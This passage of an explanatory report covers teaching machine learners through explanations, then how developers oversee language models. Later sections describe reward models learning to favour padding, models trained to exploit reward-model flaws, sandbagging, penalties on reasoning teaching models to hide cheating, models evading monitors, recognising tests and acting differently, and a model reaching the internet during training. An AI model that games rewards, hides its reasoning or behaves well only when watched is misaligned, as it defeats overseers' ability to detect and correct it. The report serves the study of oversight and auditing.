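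Schramowski and colleagues tested the idea again with 106 people, each of whom saw only one version. Over 30 images, the learner's accuracy rose from 50% to 100%. People who saw no explanations came to trust the accurate learner, but trust stayed low among those who saw wrong explanations, even though the learner's predictions were correct. Nobody in either study corrected an explanation, so the results concern what people believe about a learner rather than how well they teach it.

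### Explanations that mislead the trainer

**Early explanations.** A learner that has seen only a few examples may highlight parts of an image almost arbitrarily. Teso and Kersting acknowledge that this can draw trainers' attention to irrelevant details, and suggest hiding explanations for the first few rounds. An experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) supports their caution. People saw five images with a classifier's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Those shown uninformative explanations did worse than those shown none. A designer could start displaying explanations once those for the same few cases stay similar from one update to the next. Stable explanations may still be wrong, but ones that change completely after every example aren't worth correcting.

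An explanation may not match how the model made its prediction. LIME can give different explanations for the same prediction because it chooses the altered copies of the input at random. Teso and Kersting ran it ten times and kept the parts that it identified most often. This makes the explanation more consistent, but it could still be wrong. The trainer can check an explanation more directly by changing the part it highlights. If a map highlights the mat but the prediction stays the same on mats of every colour, the trainer shouldn't correct the model for using the mat.

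**Anchoring.** People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2021) reported that explanations could anchor trainers to the model's judgement and add to their mental workload, though they also helped people judge how far to trust the model. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier study in which people who saw correct predictions first relied too much on the system and made more mistakes, while those who saw errors first underestimated it.

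Pesenti and colleagues looked for this effect in a task closer to explanatory interactive learning, with 713 people across two experiments. Participants saw blurred photos with a box that supposedly marked a face found by a model. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. No model existed, so the researchers could control when errors appeared.

Whether people met most of the errors early or late made little difference. In the first experiment, their final boxes covered 80% of the face when the displayed box was correct and 69% when it was wrong. Anchoring could explain that gap, but so could the imprecision of dragging a box, since confirming a correct one gives a perfect result. People's boxes overlapped the wrong boxes by 18% on average. Even perfect corrections would have overlapped them by about 12.5%, because half of the wrong boxes already covered a quarter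 of the face. These results don't show whether seeing an explanation at all makes feedback worse, because every participant saw a box. Most people also know what a face looks like, whereas a trainer who is unsure of the right reason has more cause to accept the model's.

A trainer can reduce the risk by labelling the case and marking what should matter before seeing the model's answer. This takes longer, so it makes sense to do it for a sample of cases and compare the results with those from the usual procedure.

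**Unknown flaws.** The copyright tag is easy to recognise as a false cue once a map highlights it, but other cues are harder to see. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) found that people failed to identify defective models from highlight maps and relied mainly on the models' predictions. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2022) tested several kinds of explanation on models that relied on a planted cue. The explanations were ineffective when users didn't already know the cue, especially for cues such as a blurred background. Some maps also suggested that a model relied on a cue when it didn't.

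The learner's choice of cases can also hide a flaw, which Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) call narrative bias in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*. In their simple dataset, blue points surrounded 25 small clusters of red points. After about ten examples, the learner had found a few red clusters and kept querying points near their edges. It never queried the other clusters because it confidently classified them as blue. A trainer who followed its queries would have seen its predictions and explanations improve and might have concluded that it had learned the whole task.

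Popordanoska and colleagues propose that the learner summarise its predictions for ten groups of similar cases and that the trainer choose the next example. In a simulation, the trainer chose examples from the clusters that the learner had missed. But at its best, the simulated trainer always identified the group with the most errors. A real trainer would have to identify that group from the summary, which they might misread.

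### What changed in 2025 and 2026

CAIPI and the gradient penalty both require a trainer to notice and mark the false cue. Newer methods leave more of the search to software. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes a method that searches a vision model for features the model uses to recognise a class but that rarely accompany that class in unbiased images. The method identified graffiti as a false cue for freight cars and bird feeders as one for hummingbirds. Earlier research had already found both cues, so this is better evidence that the method can recover known flaws than that it can discover new ones. The method also requires a collection of images in which the cue and the class don't go together.

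*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a method in which software changes an image just enough to reverse the model's prediction, and a teacher judges whether the reversal was justified. In the mat example, turning the mat grey changes the prediction from "cube" to "ball". The teacher can see that the block is still a cube, so the altered photo becomes a training example with the label "cube". The teacher doesn't need to suspect beforehand that the model is relying on the mat. The paper reports better results than the alternatives on five datasets.

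Delzer and Bender compared this method with four others under difficult conditions, with few images and very strong false cues. Explanation-based methods generally did better than the others, and the one that used altered images was the most consistent. Bender helped develop that one, so the comparison isn't fully independent. The comparison also left out CAIPI and the original form of the gradient penalty.

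Their results also show why correction is harder outside the laboratory. All the other methods required labels showing which training images contained the cue. People can rarely label every image, and an automated labeling tool performed poorly on complex features and rare groups.

Choosing between corrected models was unreliable for a similar reason. Suppose a validation set has 200 images and the cue gives the wrong answer in only four. A model that relies entirely on the cue scores 98%. One more correct answer on those four images raises accuracy on them by 25 percentage points, so chance can determine which model looks best.

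A correction can also damage what the model did well. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) planted false cues in two image datasets and compared ways of removing them. One method, A-ClArC, reduced the model's reliance on the cue but lowered its accuracy on images both with and without the cue. The gap between the two accuracies is therefore not enough to judge a correction. For example, the gap would shrink from 25 points to 2 if accuracy fell from 95% to 65% with the cue and from 70% to 63% without it.

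### Diagnosis, correction and side effects

The order of these steps matters because a trainer who corrects the model first has nothing to compare it with afterwards.

1. **Set aside test cases that separate the likely cues from the answer.** For the block classifier, these are cubes and balls on both mats, with enough photos of each combination for one mistake not to change the result much. Keep them out of training. If no such cases exist, make some by altering the background, and remember that altered images can cause errors of their own.

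2. **Look for suspicious reasons.** Start with correct and confident predictions as well as the cases the learner asks about. The trainer should pick some cases and say what ought to matter before seeing the explanation. A cue that appears in many explanations deserves more attention than one that appears once.

3. **Change the suspected cue and nothing else.** If the prediction changes when a cube moves from the blue mat to the grey one, the model relies on the mat. If it doesn't change in any of several such trials, the explanation may be wrong and there may be nothing to correct.

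4. **Choose the simplest correction that is practical.** New data without the cue are best if they are cheap. Counterexamples suit cues that software can replace realistically. The gradient penalty suits cues that stay within a region the trainer can mark, and a readable model allows the trainer to change the rule or weight itself. Save the old version before retraining.

5. **Compare the old and new models on each group of test cases separately.** Accuracy should rise where the cue used to mislead the model, and a small fall where the cue used to help is acceptable. A fall in every group means that the correction has removed useful information as well.

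6. **Look for a replacement cue.** Repeat the inspection on the corrected model, preferably with a different explanation method from the one used in training. If it now relies on the lighting, mark that too, or go back and collect more varied photos. After two or three replacements, new photos will probably take less work than further corrections.

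## What people can see when they train language models

A trainer who marks a mat as irrelevant has seen the classifier's reasons and corrects them directly. Developers of large language models split this work between two groups. Raters, who may be paid workers or ordinary users, choose between replies, and the developer's staff inspect the resulting model. The raters see very little of that model, and the staff see which reply a rater chose but not why.

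### From a rater's choice to a trained model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater reads a prompt with two or more replies and picks the best one. The developer fits a reward model to many such choices, so that it gives each reply a score, r. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The language model then writes replies to new prompts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody reads most of these replies. The rater's choices affect them only through whatever general rule the reward model has learned.

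The replies that raters judge may not come from the model in training. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven preference datasets, including PRISM, whose replies came from 21 language models. Raters who do judge the current model may raise their standards as it improves, as people seemed to do with the virtual dogs.

Developers see more, but software selects much of it for them. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes several layers of monitoring. Probes look for patterns in the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. Other models review its written reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read a whole transcript and decide whether a person should step in. When a model reached the live internet during training in September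 2026, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

| Who | What they see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | A prompt and a few replies | The reward model, and what the language model learns from the choice |
| Developer reading transcripts | Replies, actions and written reasoning | Reasons the model didn't write down |
| Developer with tools for activations | Internal signs of traits they have chosen to measure | Traits nobody thought to measure |
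| Outside assessor | Whatever the developer gives access to | Everything else |

### Longer or more useful?

Suppose a rater picks a 300-word reply with three useful facts over a 100-word reply with two because of the extra fact. The reward model receives only the choice, which fits "prefer more facts" and "prefer more words" equally well.

A reward model with two weights shows what can happen next. Its score is one weight times the length in hundreds of words, plus another times the number of useful facts. Both weights start at zero. After each choice, training changes them by

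change in weight = α × (1 − P) × difference

α is the learning rate, P is the probability the model gave the rater's choice, and the difference is the chosen reply's value on that feature minus the rejected reply's. With α at 1 and P at 0.5, the weight on length rises to 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the weight on facts rises to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

A padded reply of 400 words and one fact scores 4.5, while a reply of 200 words and three facts scores 3.5, so the reward model gives a 73% probability that the rater would prefer the padded reply. If the rater makes more choices like the first one, both weights keep growing in the same proportion, and the model wrongly gives the padded reply an even higher probability.

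The rater cannot notice this even if they later see the trained language model write long replies full of facts, because those replies would fit both rules. Only a prompt on which length and usefulness conflict would show which rule the model had learned, just as only a cube beside the wrong bin revealed that the sorting robot had learned the wrong rule. Flattery is just as hard to detect when the reply that agrees with the rater is also correct.

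Real replies differ in far more than two ways. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume that small classes mattered and that Brown's earlier place in the alphabet did not. A standard reward model starts by treating every difference between the two options as an equally plausible reason for the choice.

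Agents that learn from rewards can go wrong in the same way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that learned to run right because the coin that earned its reward was always at that end of the level.

### Describing what raters preferred

Movva and colleagues developed a method that shows developers which features of the replies went with raters' choices. It has three steps.

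1. Software turns each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracts one reply's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses data using a few features at a time, then describes each difference. It has 32 features to draw on and uses about four per pair.
2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies that description to 300 new pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the description only if the results correlate with the feature.
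3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

The first two steps show which preferences a dataset can measure, because raters can't express a preference about something that never varies between the replies. These steps don't use the raters' choices, so a developer can run them before paying for any ratings. PRISM's replies differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In another dataset, Community Alignment, one model wrote four replies to each prompt with instructions to reflect diverse values, and the replies differed more in content.

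The third step produced some results that developers might not expect:

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

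The preferences about refusal in the two datasets conflict, so a developer who combines them may train a model on contradictory signals. The sustainability result shows why people still have to read the examples. Three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-wing, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the replies and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalise it even in answers where it matters.

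These features capture much of what raters chose, but not all of it. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, they averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model. In a sample of 5,000 choices that raters had explained in their own words, 60% of the explanations matched at least one feature active in that pair, while 33% matched at least one of four inactive features picked at random.

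The descriptions also helped to correct a reward model. In LMArena, raters often preferred an unsafe reply to a refusal. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the clearest cases and retrained the model. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and its accuracy on other subjects didn't change detectably. The test covered only the reward model, not a language model trained with it. Reversing a label also replaces the rater's judgement with the developer's, which is easier to defend for dangerous requests than for matters of taste.

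Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively right answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, because the numbers the method uses to represent a reply's meaning are unlikely to capture whether the reply is correct. The features are also only correlated with raters' choices. They describe what those choices could teach a model, but the model may learn something else.

### Letting people edit the inference

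Movva and colleagues' descriptions help developers, but the person who made the choice doesn't see them. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that person the inferences. A language model first lists reasons someone might have for choosing each option, then condenses them into named dimensions, such as "privacy" for moral dilemmas or "emotional depth" for films. After each choice, the screen shows what the model would infer about three of these dimensions, and the person can correct these inferences.

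The method then looks for the weights θ that minimise

loss = error on choices + (λ/2) × |θ|² + (μ/2) × |θ − θ̄|²

The middle term penalizes large weights. The last term pulls the weights towards θ̄, the values implied by the person's corrections, and μ sets how strong that pull is.

In two experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films, making 20 choices each. Without any corrections, the model predicted choices it hadn't seen better with the named dimensions than with the same number of random ones, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The table shows what corrections added. In its last two columns, positive numbers mean that people preferred the summary of their tastes that used their corrections.

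| How people corrected inferences | Accuracy, dilemmas | Accuracy, films | Preference for summary, dilemmas | Preference for summary, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept or removed each one | +4.5 points | −0.7 points | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Chose one of five levels | +2.3 points | +2.6 points | +0.64 | +1.37 |

People who kept or removed inferences about films clearly preferred the corrected summary, but it didn't predict their choices any better (p = 0.84 for an improvement). The students who misread the PR2 robot's gaze also felt they understood a learner better, although they didn't. A rater's approval of a summary is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned the right rule. Developers should test the summary on new choices.

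Corrections helped most when people had made few choices, which is also when the most rules still fit those choices. The accuracy figures are somewhat favourable because Wojtowicz and colleagues chose the settings used to calculate them after the experiment. The weaker settings used during the sessions produced smaller gains.

The researchers didn't test whether people could use the method to train a language model. In a collection of language-model replies, they found 15 dimensions, including conciseness and depth. These captured only 6% of the variation between replies, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films, so people rating chatbot replies would be correcting a much less complete picture.

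### Looking for traits inside the model

A developer can also look for a trait in the model's activations. A persona vector, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, is a direction in these activations that corresponds to a character trait. Software needs only a description of the trait, such as flattery. It prompts the model to write some replies that show the trait and some that don't, then calculates

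persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

The developer can measure how far along this direction the model's ordinary replies lie. If they lie a tenth of the way from the plain average to the flattering average before a round of training and halfway afterwards, the training has probably made the model more flattering. The developer can learn this without waiting for a flattering reply to appear in a test.

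*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, also applied it to training data before the model was trained on it. Training on replies that lay further along a vector than the model's own replies tended to push the model towards that trait. This gives developers a warning that raters can't give, since training on thousands of replies may shift the model's character even if each one looks harmless. But a persona vector only measures a trait that someone has thought to describe, and it can also pick up something that merely accompanies the trait in the sample replies.

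Researchers can plant a problem in a model to test whether investigators can find it without being told what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught a model about flaws in reward models and trained it to exploit some of them. It then exploited others that the training had never rewarded, so it had learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models score highly. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, using the training data, the model's behaviour and its activations. The team that failed had no access to the training data or the model's internals.

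The test used one model and four teams, so the difference could also reflect the investigators' skill. It was arguably easier than a real audit because the teams had reason to expect a problem. Still, it is better evidence than an audit of an ordinary model, where nobody knows the right answer and a clean report may mean only that the auditors missed the problem. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applied auditing games to models that deliberately underperform in tests.

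Outside auditors depend on the developer for this kind of access. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, these groups can receive saved versions of models, training data, source code and monitoring systems. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and they will examine several claims, including that training didn't reward models for subverting oversight. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the agreements don't provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

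### When grading the reasoning hides it

Many recent language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can learn about the model by reading these steps, without special tools. For example, if a model's answer passes a test but its chain of thought describes cheating, the developer can see that something is wrong.

It is tempting to penalise such reasoning during training. Suppose cheating earns 10 points, honest work earns 6, and a grader takes off 5 points whenever the reasoning mentions cheating:

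| What the model does | Task | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats and writes about it | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Works honestly | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Cheats and doesn't write about it | 10 | 0 | 10 |

With the penalty, honest work scores higher than cheating that the model describes in its reasoning, but cheating that it leaves out of its reasoning scores highest. Training can therefore remove the evidence of cheating without stopping it. A developer who then reads the reasoning will find no sign of cheating and may conclude that the penalty worked. The corrected horse classifier's highlight maps left the same doubt about whether the correction had worked.

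Baker and colleagues demonstrated the effect at OpenAI in 2025, and OpenAI has a policy against grading reasoning during training. But in 2026 OpenAI disclosed, in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, that automated graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear drop in how much the reasoning revealed, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

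Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined OpenAI's evidence. OpenAI had shown that access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores, and that the reasoning stayed about equally revealing by a general measure. These results make a large effect unlikely, but they do not rule out a small one that matters.

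In the review's hypothetical example, a model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the runs that the faulty grader scored, and the grader lowers its score only in those runs. The grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's runs, so the problem would affect 15 runs in a million. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and the general measure wouldn't change. Training is so extensive that even this weak pressure might be enough. The reviewer put the chance that the models had learned to suppress such statements at about 3%, and thought OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern about deploying them.

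Other developers have made the same mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function when Anthropic trained Claude Mythos. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, summarises OpenAI's training guidelines of September 29, 2026, which recommend hiding a model's reasoning from automated graders. Graders can still penalise cheating that shows in the model's actions. With the reasoning hidden, training can't directly correct a fault visible only there, but people and monitoring software can still find it.

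Hiding a model's reasoning from graders doesn't fully protect it. Redwood Research notes that training on the model's answers can still change how it reasons, and that a new model may copy uninformative reasoning from an older one whose outputs it learns from.

### How much current reasoning reveals

OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

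By this standard, OpenAI's best model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to read than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on September 3, reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and is better at controlling what it writes there.

OpenAI measures this control by asking a model to change its reasoning in a specified way. When the company first reported the measure, for GPT-5.4 Thinking, reasoning models almost universally failed, as The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported, and OpenAI considered that a good sign. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the later results for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words):

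| Model | Followed instructions to change its reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

A model that can control its reasoning doesn't necessarily use that ability to hide anything. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's distinction between ordinary tests and adversarial ones, in which researchers try to make the model evade its monitors. Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from adversarial tests. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors in some of OpenAI's tests.

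OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but if the monitors rely partly on written reasoning, a model that reveals less in its reasoning will receive fewer flags for the same behaviour. Counting only violations visible in the model's actions would make the comparison more convincing.

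A model's written reasoning can become less informative without any attempt to hide it. A more capable model can solve harder problems without writing out the steps, and shorter reasoning costs less to run. Inc. Russia describes OpenAI's finding that a smaller model with long reasoning can sometimes match a larger one with short reasoning. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, so a developer may have to spend more for easier monitoring.

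A model's design also affects how much of its reasoning people can follow. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' concerns about looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word. The experts feared that other companies would extend the technique until people couldn't follow a model's reasoning steps at all, though they didn't necessarily think it made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow.

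OpenAI has published much of its test suite so that other developers can report monitorability in the same way. In its safety overview, OpenAI concludes that developers also need ways to audit a model without relying on its chain of thought.

### Models that recognise a test

Everything a developer sees before release comes from training or testing. This evidence is useful only if the model behaves the same way in ordinary use. Under covariate shift, the learner meets new situations and can behave differently. Language models can also recognise that they are being tested and respond differently. Researchers call this ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness.

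In a study published in September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions for o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI has since acknowledged that models' awareness of being evaluated has influenced the results of alignment tests.

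Newer studies measure how well models can recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from 13 benchmarks and from real use and asked how likely each transcript was to be a test. The models scored above 0.75 on AUROC, where guessing would score 0.5. Given one transcript of each kind, a model with such a score would give the test the higher rating more than 75% of the time.

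Needham and colleagues reported scores of up to 0.83 overall on an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts, and up to 0.95 on tasks in which the model acts as an agent. The two sets of results don't show a trend, because the wording of the question and the model that produced the transcripts both affect the score. Both measure what models can do when asked. *EvalDetectBench* doesn't address how often models consider the question on their own, or act on the answer.

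Developers could search a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that the model is unaware of the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) searched the activations of six openly available models for a representation of being tested, checked whether the models mentioned it in their output, and altered the activations to see whether behaviour changed. What the models represented internally didn't always match what they wrote. In one family of models, this awareness was present before any training on human examples. It grew stronger during that training and then stayed about the same, while the effect of altering the activations kept growing at every later stage.

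Good behaviour under observation becomes weaker evidence when a model can recognise tests. For example, a model might misbehave in 10% of cases when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. The more tests it recognises, the less misbehaviour its trainers will see.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour in tests | Clean tests in a row needed to make this model's passing less than 5% likely |
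|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 29 |
| 90% | 1% | 299 |
| All | 0% | No number is enough |

The model's behaviour in use is the same in every row. Running more tests helps only if the model fails to recognise some of them as tests, and the developer doesn't know what share it fails to recognise. Tests that closely resemble real work should be harder to recognise, and records of the model's behaviour after release provide a check that doesn't depend on tests.

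In guidelines published in September, OpenAI recommends tracking whether models recognise tests during training and setting thresholds that block further progress. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts that current auditing methods will become less effective and that models will notice more often when someone is evaluating or training them. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based partly on how well their models predict text, and commit not to cross them until monitoring reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to monitors that read the chain of thought.
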